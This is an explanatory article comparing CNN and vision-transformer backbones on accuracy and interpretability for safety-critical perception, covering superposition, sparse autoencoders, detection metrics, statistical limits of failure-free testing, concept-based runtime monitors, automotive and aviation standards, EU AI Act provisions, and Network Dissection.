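# Accuracy and interpretability in the choice of vision architectures for safety-critical use

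## What is compared when a vision model is chosen

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a description of it, which may be one label for the whole image, a set of boxes around objects, or a label for every pixel. Driver-assistance systems use such networks to find pedestrians and lane markings, and hospitals use them to read scans. Most vision networks have a backbone, which turns the image into numbers called features that summarise its contents, and a smaller head, which turns those features into a prediction. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write this as ŷ = g(f(x)), where x is the image, f the backbone, g the head and ŷ the prediction.

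Engineers generally take an existing backbone, usually with weights from training on a large photo collection, and train it further on their own task. They usually compare candidates by accuracy, or how often they are right on test images. Candidates also differ in representational clarity, which is how well a network's internal features correspond to concepts that people can recognise and predict. A safety engineer has reason to care about both when they have to argue that a detector responds to pedestrians and not to the crossings they stand on.

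### One street image through two networks

Suppose a camera takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture of a street where a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a parked van. The network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network (CNN) processes the grids with filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, typically covering 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network slides the filter across the picture, multiplies the weights by the pixel values at each position, adds up the products and usually sets negative sums to zero. The output is a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. Each filter in the next layer takes all 64 channels as input, so it can respond to combinations of patterns, such as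 edges that form a curve. Filters in later layers can respond to curves that form a wheel.

Deeper in the network, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels increases. The layer table in *Wider or Deeper* (2016), a study of ResNet-type CNNs, shows a network that starts with 64 channels on a 224 × 224 grid and ends with 4,096 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Neighboring cells in the last grid are 32 pixels apart in the street image, but each cell is computed from a wider area. A classification head then typically averages over the grid and computes one score per class.

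A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. In the original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the patches measure 16 × 16 pixels, so the street image yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the base-size model), and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, every vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. In the other step, a small network (the MLP block) transforms each vector separately. The head takes the final state of the class token as its input. Because attention connects all the patches, a patch that shows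 the pedestrian's shoe can draw on the patch that shows her head in the first layer, while a CNN needs many layers before one filter covers both.

A vision model's architecture determines which values in the network can influence which others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a CNN is built so that each output depends on a small neighborhood of the input, and so that shifting an object shifts the response. Their transformer has little of this built in and must learn from data how image patches relate in space. Training determines everything else in both kinds of model, including what each filter in a CNN responds to. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of comparable size. After pretraining on 303 million images, their largest model reached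 88.55% on ImageNet, level with or slightly above the best CNN at the time.

Researchers have since developed architectures between the two designs. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) lists transformers that bring back locality, CNNs with modernised training and larger filters, hybrids, and designs that drop both convolution and attention. These differences may not matter much. In *LUMA*, Nauen, Billimoria and colleagues (2026) attached the same head to 20 backbones with the same pretraining, most of them transformer variants. A few performed very poorly on high-resolution images, but the good ones from several families performed similarly. Changing the pretraining of a fixed architecture affected the results much more.

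Clarity can also differ between models with the same architecture. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to point to where a feature would respond in a new image. Four base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches, each trained in a different way, scored between 71.4 and 86 on a scale where 50 is chance. A comparison of CNNs with transformers that ignores how each was trained may therefore reflect differences in training rather than architecture.

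### Units, concepts and directions

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of another type of layer. A concept is a visual property that people can name, such as a wheel, a stripe or a pedestrian's leg. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) mainly concerns concepts that do not appear in the network's output. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs "pedestrian" and never "leg", but whether it represents legs internally matters when assessing it.

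The activations of a layer together form one point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for one concept. In the simplest case, the direction runs along an axis, so a single unit stands for the concept. According to Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, directions have become the standard because networks tend to spread a concept over many units.

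How easily a transformer can be interpreted also depends on which numbers one inspects. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a non-linear function acts separately on each CNN channel and on each neuron in a transformer's MLP blocks, which gives each of these axes a special status. The vectors passed from layer to layer have no such axes, because one could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the next weights, and get exactly the same outputs. So there is no reason to expect any single number in those vectors to mean something, even if directions in the vector space do.

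### Why one unit often means several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. A hypothetical layer with two units, A and B, and three features shows how this works.

| What the image contains | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
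| wheel | 1 | 0 |
| stripe | 0 | 1 |
| leg | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| wheel and stripe | 1 | 1 |

Unit A responds to both wheels and legs, so inspecting it alone reveals no single meaning. The next layer can still distinguish wheels, stripes and legs. It measures how far the activations extend along each feature's direction and discards readings of 0.7 or less. For a leg, the wheel and stripe readings are 0.7 each and are discarded, while the leg reading is about 1 and is kept. When a wheel and a stripe appear together, however, the leg reading is 1.4, higher than the wheel or stripe reading, and the layer detects a leg that isn't there. If wheels and stripes rarely appear together, training may still produce this arrangement because it lets the network represent the third feature.

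Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in very small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network two dimensions for five features. It stored only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

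*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that superposition and polysemantic units are also distinct. If two units store two features along the diagonals instead of the axes, both units are polysemantic, even though two units can represent two features without superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a few active features h from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds x from them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the common form, which is the same for images as for text:

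h = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here σ is a non-linear function that usually sets negative values to zero, and training finds the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets the balance. The dictionary could rebuild the activations (0.7, 0.7) from the table as "wheel 0.7 plus stripe 0.7", at a penalty of 1.4λ, or as "leg 1", at a penalty of λ, so it learns to use "leg 1". For (1, 1), this gives the wrong result, because "leg 1.43" has a lower penalty than the true "wheel 1 plus stripe 1". A sparse autoencoder therefore recovers features only to the extent that they are rare and seldom occur together.

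Dictionaries used in practice are larger. Colin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 7,680 features, ten times the width of the layer, for their base-size transformers, and used a hard limit of 38 active features per patch instead of a penalty. The method seems to separate concepts less cleanly in images than in text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a score for single-concept features of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at the same layer of a model that handles both.

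### Measures of accuracy

The standard measure for classification is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. The best single network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, had a top-1 accuracy of 80.62% on ImageNet (an error of 19.38%).

A detector must also put its box in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this as the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 8 pixels further right. The overlap is 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels, the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800, and the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 and as a miss at 0.7.

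Mean average precision is calculated from these hits. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the version used with COCO, a popular detection dataset with 80 object categories. The calculation ranks the detections in a category by confidence and goes down the list, recording after each detection the precision (the share of detections so far that are hits) and the recall (the share of real objects found). At each of 101 evenly spaced recall levels, it takes the best precision available at that recall or higher, then averages these values. If there are two pedestrians and the ranked detections are a hit, a false alarm and a hit, the precision used is 1 up to a recall of one half and 0.67 beyond it, so the average precision is about 0.83. The final figure is the mean over all categories and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The badly placed box above counts as a hit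 at four of the ten thresholds.

When a network labels every pixel, the IoU for a class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by that number plus the false alarms and misses. In *Backbone Matters*, Rassekh (2026) explains that the share of correct pixels is not enough for driving scenes because road and sky cover most of the picture. Of 46 mid-ranking models in the paper's comparison, 40 labelled 78–86% of pixels correctly, but none of the 46 had a mean IoU above 44.3%.

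A backbone's accuracy also depends on the head attached to it. In Rassekh's tests, EfficientNet-B4 reached a mean IoU of 62.6% with one head and 42.6% with another. ImageNet accuracy is a poor substitute for a test on the actual task. Across the backbones Nauen and colleagues tested, it correlated at only about 0.52 with segmentation quality on high-resolution street scenes. Testing on images that resemble the training images can also hide differences between backbones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that detectors with CNN and transformer backbones performed about equally well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the transformers were clearly ahead of every CNN except ConvNeXt-B.

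### Inspecting a network or designing it to be readable

An engineer who wants clear features can inspect ordinary backbones after training and weigh the findings when choosing one. Inspection works on any trained network and doesn't change its accuracy, but it can only find what the network happened to learn. The engineer can instead pick a network that is interpretable by design, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then decides from those predictions. Wan and colleagues rate such designs higher on both readability and faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning, but warn that the designs are harder to apply and may be less accurate.

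Clarity is different from faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A detector may contain a feature that responds only to legs, yet base its decision on the zebra crossing. Although that feature is clear, "it saw legs" would be a false explanation of the decision. A full printout of the weights would be faithful but unreadable.

A heatmap colours the parts of one image that contributed most to one decision. If it highlights a pedestrian's legs, it doesn't show whether the network encodes legs, striped trousers or dark shapes against a pale road. More generally, Schwalbe points out that heatmaps apply to single images and give no insight into internal encodings. Heatmap quality also varies by method and measure. When Wan and colleagues compared twelve heatmap methods on bird photos, the one with the second most compact maps came tenth on a test of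 faithfulness. A larger backbone does not reliably improve heatmaps either. On a COVID-19 imaging dataset, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports nearly the same localisation score for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on an 18-layer ResNet (0.258) as on a 101-layer one (0.253).

### Does clarity cost accuracy?

Many surveys of explainable AI treat a trade-off between performance and transparency as settled, as Wan and colleagues note. The claim that this trade-off exists combines two questions that need different evidence.

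For networks designed to be interpretable, the natural way to measure how the constraint affects accuracy is to train the same backbone with and without it. *OPAL* (2026), which presents an interpretable image classifier, reports such a test. The interpretable version matched or beat its ordinary counterpart in 39 of 45 pairings of backbone and dataset, and was at most one percentage point less accurate in the others. These are the developers' own figures, and they cover only CNN backbones. They are evidence against a fixed loss of accuracy for interpretability, provided that people can understand the interpretable version, which accuracy figures don't measure.

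Among six ordinary transformer backbones, Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clarity of a model's features, and they conclude that the relationship is "neither a tradeoff nor a free lunch". However, all three of their clarity measures fell as accuracy rose, and with only six models, even a correlation of −0.60 was not significant (p = 0.209), so they could have missed a moderate trade-off.

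A firmer answer would need more networks with matched training, accuracy figures from the task at hand, and a clarity score that is comparable across networks. Such a score is hard to produce. In an earlier study where people picked out the images that activate a unit, a ResNet-50 scored higher than a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues measured how often people answered correctly without useful examples, and when they subtracted that from each score, the vision transformer ranked higher.

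## What safety engineering needs to know about a perception model's internals

Engineers who put a vision network into a car or a scanner usually have to justify their trust in it with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Most of that evidence is test results, which reveal common failures well but rare ones poorly. The need to find rare failures is the main reason for a safety engineer to look inside a network, and so to care how clear its features are.

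### How far failure-free testing goes

Suppose a detector meets n pedestrians in a test and misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. If a detector misses none of 10,000 pedestrians, we can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 3,300. Establishing a bound of one in a million takes about three million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million with a single miss. Even a perfect score on ImageNet's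 50,000 validation photos would only support a bound of about 1 in 17,000. Two backbones with the same excellent test score could differ a hundredfold in how often they fail.

A camera running at 30 frames per second collects three million frames in about 28 hours, but consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat against the same wall, so a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If each pedestrian stays in view for four seconds, three million frames contain 25,000 encounters, and a run with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 8,300 encounters. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 120 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.5, the three million frames are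 equivalent to about 50,000 independent frames. The engineer has to assume a value for ρ, because it can't be estimated from a run with no failures. The encounters are also correlated with each other, because a test fleet drives in a few cities, with one type of camera, in one season's weather.

The bound also holds only for the conditions that the test sampled. A detector might complete three million independent encounters without a miss, all in dry weather. If 1% of the pedestrians the car later meets are walking in snow, and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of those, its overall miss rate is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the bound. The dry-weather data could not have revealed this. Retraining the network also voids the bound, because the clean run used the old weights. So does correcting every failure in a test set and then rerunning the same test.

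It is often unclear what failure rate a perception model has to meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions and hand back to the driver otherwise. The target for a single frame may well be much looser than one in a million, since a car can track objects over many frames and check the camera against radar. But that reasoning requires failures to be independent between the camera and the radar, or between one frame and the next, and the test data rarely establish this.

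### What inspection could add

In her thesis on automotive perception, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), Schwalbe sorts the errors of vision networks into failures of ordinary generalisation (such as overfitting), failures of robustness, and faults in the network's internal logic. More varied test images help directly with the first two. But a network with faulty internal logic may give the right answer on every test image, so finding the fault can take another kind of evidence.

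Shortcuts are the clearest example of why safety engineers need to know which features a model uses. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training and test images stand on zebra crossings, a network can learn to rely on the crossing and still score well. An engineer who discovers that detections depend on a stripe feature knows to photograph pedestrians on plain asphalt, and can do so before anyone is hurt.

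Inspection may also connect a requirement to what the network represents. The claim that a detector will find half-hidden people is more credible if the detector represents legs, arms and heads separately. Schwalbe proposes checking whether the network encodes the concepts that matter for its task, whether its representations stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a pedestrian's height, and whether concepts with similar meanings have similar concept vectors. She also describes proxy models, which take the detected concepts as input and imitate the network's decisions using rules an engineer can read.

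After a failure, engineers want to know where in the network the fault lies. *Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) applies the search for single points of failure, an idea from conventional software safety, to four CNNs trained on ImageNet. The study switched off one filter at a time and recorded how much confidence each network lost on 150 photos of mountain bikes and 150 of street signs, all of which the intact network classified with a confidence above 0.8. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, single filters had little effect on average. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are built for efficiency and have narrow early layers, switching off one filter could cause a wrong answer. Accuracy figures don't show this difference between architectures. The difference is also separate from interpretability, since a filter can be critical without representing anything a person could name. The study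 predates the wide use of vision transformers and covers only two classes.

### Checking a rule inside a detector

Many safety requirements relate everyday concepts to one another, as in Schwalbe's example, "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A standard detector has no output for eyes, so nobody can check this rule from the outputs alone. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) therefore extract the missing concepts from the detector's layers in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*.

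For each concept, they train a small linear model on the activations of one layer. At every cell of the grid it computes a weighted sum of the channels and turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, for instance for "this is part of a leg". Its weights form a concept vector, and the detector itself stays unchanged. The training labels came from COCO, where annotators have marked the positions of people's joints and eyes. The rule in the experiments was that body parts belong to people. In simplified form, for a pixel p:

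F(p) = IsBodyPart(p) → IsPerson(p)

IsBodyPart combines the concept models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. IsPerson is the confidence of the predicted person box that covers the pixel, or 0 if no box covers it.

Fuzzy logic allows values between true and false. In one of the versions that Schwalbe and her co-authors tried, "a or b" has the value a + b − ab, and "a implies b" has the value 1 − a + ab. Suppose only the lower legs of the pedestrian behind the van are visible, and at one pixel the leg model returns 0.8 and the ankle model 0.5. The value for "body part" is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If the detector has drawn a person box there with a confidence of 0.95, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.855 = 0.955. If it has drawn no box, the value is 0.1, and a monitor that raises an alarm below 0.5 flags the spot. The check needs a single pass through the network and no extra labels,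 so it can run while the car is driving.

Schwalbe and colleagues applied the rule to two detectors, Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and the smaller EfficientDet-D1. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed a person across at least half of any 33 × 33 pixel window, roughly the size of a head. The monitor scored about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and at most 0.70 for EfficientDet at ranking faulty images above sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For EfficientDet, when the threshold was set so that at least 95% of alarms were right, the monitor found only about a tenth of the faulty images. At a setting that found 98% of them, about 60% of alarms were right.

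The paper's claim that a single rule uncovers a substantial proportion of detection errors seems generous, at least for Mask R-CNN. The best version of the monitor for that model scored 0.975 on an F-score that weights recall far above precision. With 27.7% of images faulty, as the paper reports, a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would get the same score.

Under the rule, Mask R-CNN scored about 0.99 for consistency and EfficientDet about 0.98. Mask R-CNN was also more accurate, so the consistency score would not have changed the choice between them. Examining the worst violations was more useful. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. An engineer can act on findings like these by collecting the right training images.

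The scheme depends on the quality of the concept models, which was poor. Even in Mask R-CNN, with the threshold tuned, the predicted leg regions overlapped with the labelled ones at an IoU of only 0.33, and the ankle regions at 0.21. An alarm may therefore come from a bad concept model rather than a bad detector, and retraining the concept model may give a somewhat different vector. The rule also can only fire when some layer has registered a body part, so it misses any pedestrian the network has overlooked altogether. Schwalbe and colleagues add that rules about anatomy carry human assumptions, which could make the resulting safety guarantees unfair, and that the method, like any other test, needs representative test data.

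### What the standards and the law require

Three ISO documents matter most for road vehicles. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system can't recognise people against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends both to AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers first identify the parts to which ISO 26262 still applies unchanged, then use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and its models.

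In 2021, Diviš and Hrúz complained that neither ISO 26262 nor the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 defined a validation process or metrics for networks of this kind. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) searched the current versions of both standards, ISO/PAS 8800 and guidance from the University of York for every demand for explanatory evidence. They took mainly the sequence of development stages from ISO 26262. They found a duty in ISO 21448 to identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. ISO/PAS 8800 goes further, with an annex that treats explainability as a safety-related property and clauses on safety analysis that call for developers to identify the faults and insufficiencies that lead to AI errors. Priyadershi and colleagues read those clauses together with the specification's model of how a triggering condition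 leads to an error that spreads through the system.

None of this prescribes a method. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), says that the specification is not limited to particular AI methods and that detailed requirements on product characteristics are impossible, given the range of applications and the speed of change. The annex on safety-related properties is informative, which means it offers guidance and imposes no obligations. Another informative annex, on architectural and development measures, may be the closest the specification comes to addressing representational clarity. In the August 2024 draft, that annex listed "interpretable latent features" as an example, alongside saliency maps (heatmaps), data augmentation and some fifteen other measures. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so the wording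 may change. A separate technical specification on explainability for AI in general, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), catalogues approaches from which a developer can choose, covering both after-the-fact explanation and inherently interpretable components.

In aviation, binding rules are still in preparation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal includes explainability, technical robustness and risk mitigation, and its requirements increase with the AI's authority and effect on safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the individual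 branches of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA maintains a concept paper as guidance, and the June 2026 version extends it to what EASA calls advanced automation.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limits. Because these requirements concern what users can understand about outputs, a provider could meet them without knowing what any unit in the network responds to.

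For cars, even this requirement does not apply directly. The Act lists vehicles under EU type approval among products that have their own safety legislation, and exempts them from most of its provisions. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Aviation is on the same list, which is why EASA is writing its own rules. When the Act passed in 2024, medical devices were on a separate list of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, so a network that reads scans can fall under Article 13. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028.

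None of these texts requires a particular architecture or sets a minimum clarity score. A manufacturer may still choose the clearer of two backbones to strengthen its safety case, using the clarity score as supporting evidence.

### The dispute over explanations as safety evidence

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. When a heatmap highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to a sign of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or some texture that means nothing to a radiologist. She may assume whatever explanation seems sensible and trust the network more than she should. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, both at the hospital that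 supplied the data and elsewhere, and advise against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, make a related criticism from within safety engineering. They derived 19 criteria from the standards and checked whether the type of output each of six explanation methods produces could, in principle, meet them. SHAP, which ranks input features by their influence on a prediction, failed nine. A ranked list can't contain a chain from cause to effect, however well someone computes it. Grad-CAM heatmaps failed 14 criteria, and causal models, which represent such chains explicitly, failed none. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, and the scores depend on reading "cause" in the standards strictly, as what would happen if someone intervened. The researchers concede that other readings would be more neutral between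 methods.

However, the causal model had the right type of output but was still wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the methods on a driving model, using 1,996 real clips to which they added fog, rain, motion blur and other disturbances. The fitted causal model connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned path, or four at a more lenient statistical threshold, while a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. When they tried to infer the cause of an error from signals further along in the system, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

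Much of this criticism concerns heatmaps and feature rankings, which explain single predictions. The objection that nobody knows what the highlighted region stands for doesn't apply to a test of what a unit or concept vector responds to across thousands of images. But such a test doesn't establish a cause in the strict sense, because a detector may contain a leg feature without using it. Engineers would have to suppress the feature and see whether detections fail, much as Diviš and Hrúz did with filters whose meaning they didn't know.

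Defenders of inspection can reply that validation and inspection catch different faults. Validation detects any failure that occurs under the sampled conditions, even if nobody had thought of its cause. Inspection only finds what someone looks for, but it can point to failures under conditions that the test data lack. For example, the detector that relies on zebra crossings passes every test in a city where people cross at them. Sceptics reasonably answer that it should be tested in another city, just as they recommend validation at outside sites for hospitals. This works less well when the missing condition is rare or unknown. An engineer who has found the stripe feature knows what to test next, and a few hundred well-chosen images may then reveal more than another million ordinary ones.

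On this view, inspection helps engineers decide where to test, and its findings count as evidence only after a test confirms them. Some advocates of explainable AI claim more than this, but it would be enough to justify choosing the backbone with clearer features when two are similarly accurate. To find out whether inspection works this way in practice, an experiment could give two teams the same detector with planted faults and the same number of hours, have one team inspect the network's features while the other collects more test images, and count the faults each team finds.

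## Matching single units to labelled concepts

An engineer needs a numerical measure of interpretability to weigh it against accuracy. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) proposed an early one for CNNs. It treats each unit as a crude segmentation model. If a unit is active where images show wheels and inactive almost everywhere else, it counts as a wheel detector. A layer scores higher the more concepts it has detectors for.

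### From activation map to detector

The method needs images in which someone has marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled such a collection, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

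The procedure for one unit k is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map, the coarse grid of values in its channel.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed, counting all positions in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid cells with weighted averages.
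4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. They form the unit's mask M(x).
5. Compare this mask with the labelled mask L(x) of every concept c:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as c, so a unit is compared with a texture only on images that have texture labels. The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues then count the different concepts that have a detector in the layer and call this the number of unique detectors. For example, ten wheel detectors and one stripe detector count as two unique detectors.

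Suppose the dataset has 100 images of 100 × 100 pixels, all labelled for objects and parts. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of these million pixels, or 5,000.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the unit's mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leg | 8,000 | 2,600 | 10,400 | 0.25 |
| person | 40,000 | 3,600 | 41,400 | 0.087 |
| wheel | 3,000 | 300 | 7,700 | 0.039 |

The unit is labelled a leg detector. More of its mask lies on people than on legs, but people cover so many pixels that the union is much larger. Even if the whole mask lay on people, the IoU for "person" would be only 5,000/40,000 = 0.125. The fixed 0.5% threshold therefore puts concepts that fill large areas at a disadvantage.

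The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept and a unit's mask each cover 5,000 pixels, an overlap of 385 pixels is enough, so a unit can count as a detector with 92% of its mask outside the concept. The leg unit's 0.25 would be a very good score in a real network.

Bau and colleagues also showed crowd workers the 15 image patches that most strongly activated a unit of AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012, and asked whether the unit's label described most of them. The workers accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%. The test covered only units that people had already found interpretable, so the acceptance rate over all units may well be lower.

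### The rotation test

Earlier research had found random mixtures of units to be just as meaningful as single units. If so, any set of axes through the activation space should yield about as many detectors as the single units do. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones.

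If a layer has one unit for wheels and one for stripes, rotating its activations by 45 degrees turns those for a wheel from (1, 0) into (0.7, 0.7) and those for a stripe from (0, 1) into (−0.7, 0.7). The second unit then responds to both wheels and stripes. The network's output can stay the same, because the next layer can undo the rotation.

After the rotation, AlexNet had 80% fewer unique detectors. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated one. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other, so an engineer can't judge from accuracy alone how readable the units are. The rotated layer still had a fifth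 as many unique detectors as the original, which suggests that the count for an ordinary layer includes some matches that random directions would also produce.

The test used a CNN layer. The vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer have axes with no special status, so a low count of unique detectors there would show only that features don't line up with single numbers in them, not that the transformer lacks clear features.

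### Which architecture comes first

Zhou and colleagues count the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. (DenseNet is a CNN in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, and VGG and GoogLeNet are CNNs from 2014.) They conclude that deeper architectures seem more interpretable. But VGG comes first when they divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer.

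VGG-16 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, while ResNet-152 has 2,048. A wider layer has more chances to match a concept, which raises its count. But its ratio of matched concepts to units is lower, because several units often match the same concept and Broden contains only 1,197 concepts. Even with a detector for every concept, ResNet-152 could not exceed a ratio of 0.58, while VGG-16 could in principle reach 1.

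Zhou and colleagues prefer the count because it better reflects the diversity of concepts in a network, though they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. It seems the better choice for an engineer who wants a backbone that separates many concepts. Someone who has to inspect a layer unit by unit would care more about the share of units that are detectors, including duplicates. For a pedestrian detector, it may be more useful to check whether legs, arms and heads each have a unit that detects them than to use either measure.

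The comparison also can't separate the effects of depth and width, since the deeper networks tended to have wider final layers. Bau and colleagues varied width more or less by itself. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units and added an averaging step before the prediction. The new network had many more unique detectors and was about half a percentage point less accurate. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Some of ResNet's lead may therefore come from its width.

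### Effects of training

Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on scene photos to see what else changes the number of detectors. Three runs from different random starting weights had similar numbers and nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%. A network trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%.

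Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily, with the same effect as their random rotation. This is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although the gain in accuracy was small. It doesn't settle the choice between architectures, since ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still have the largest numbers of unique detectors.

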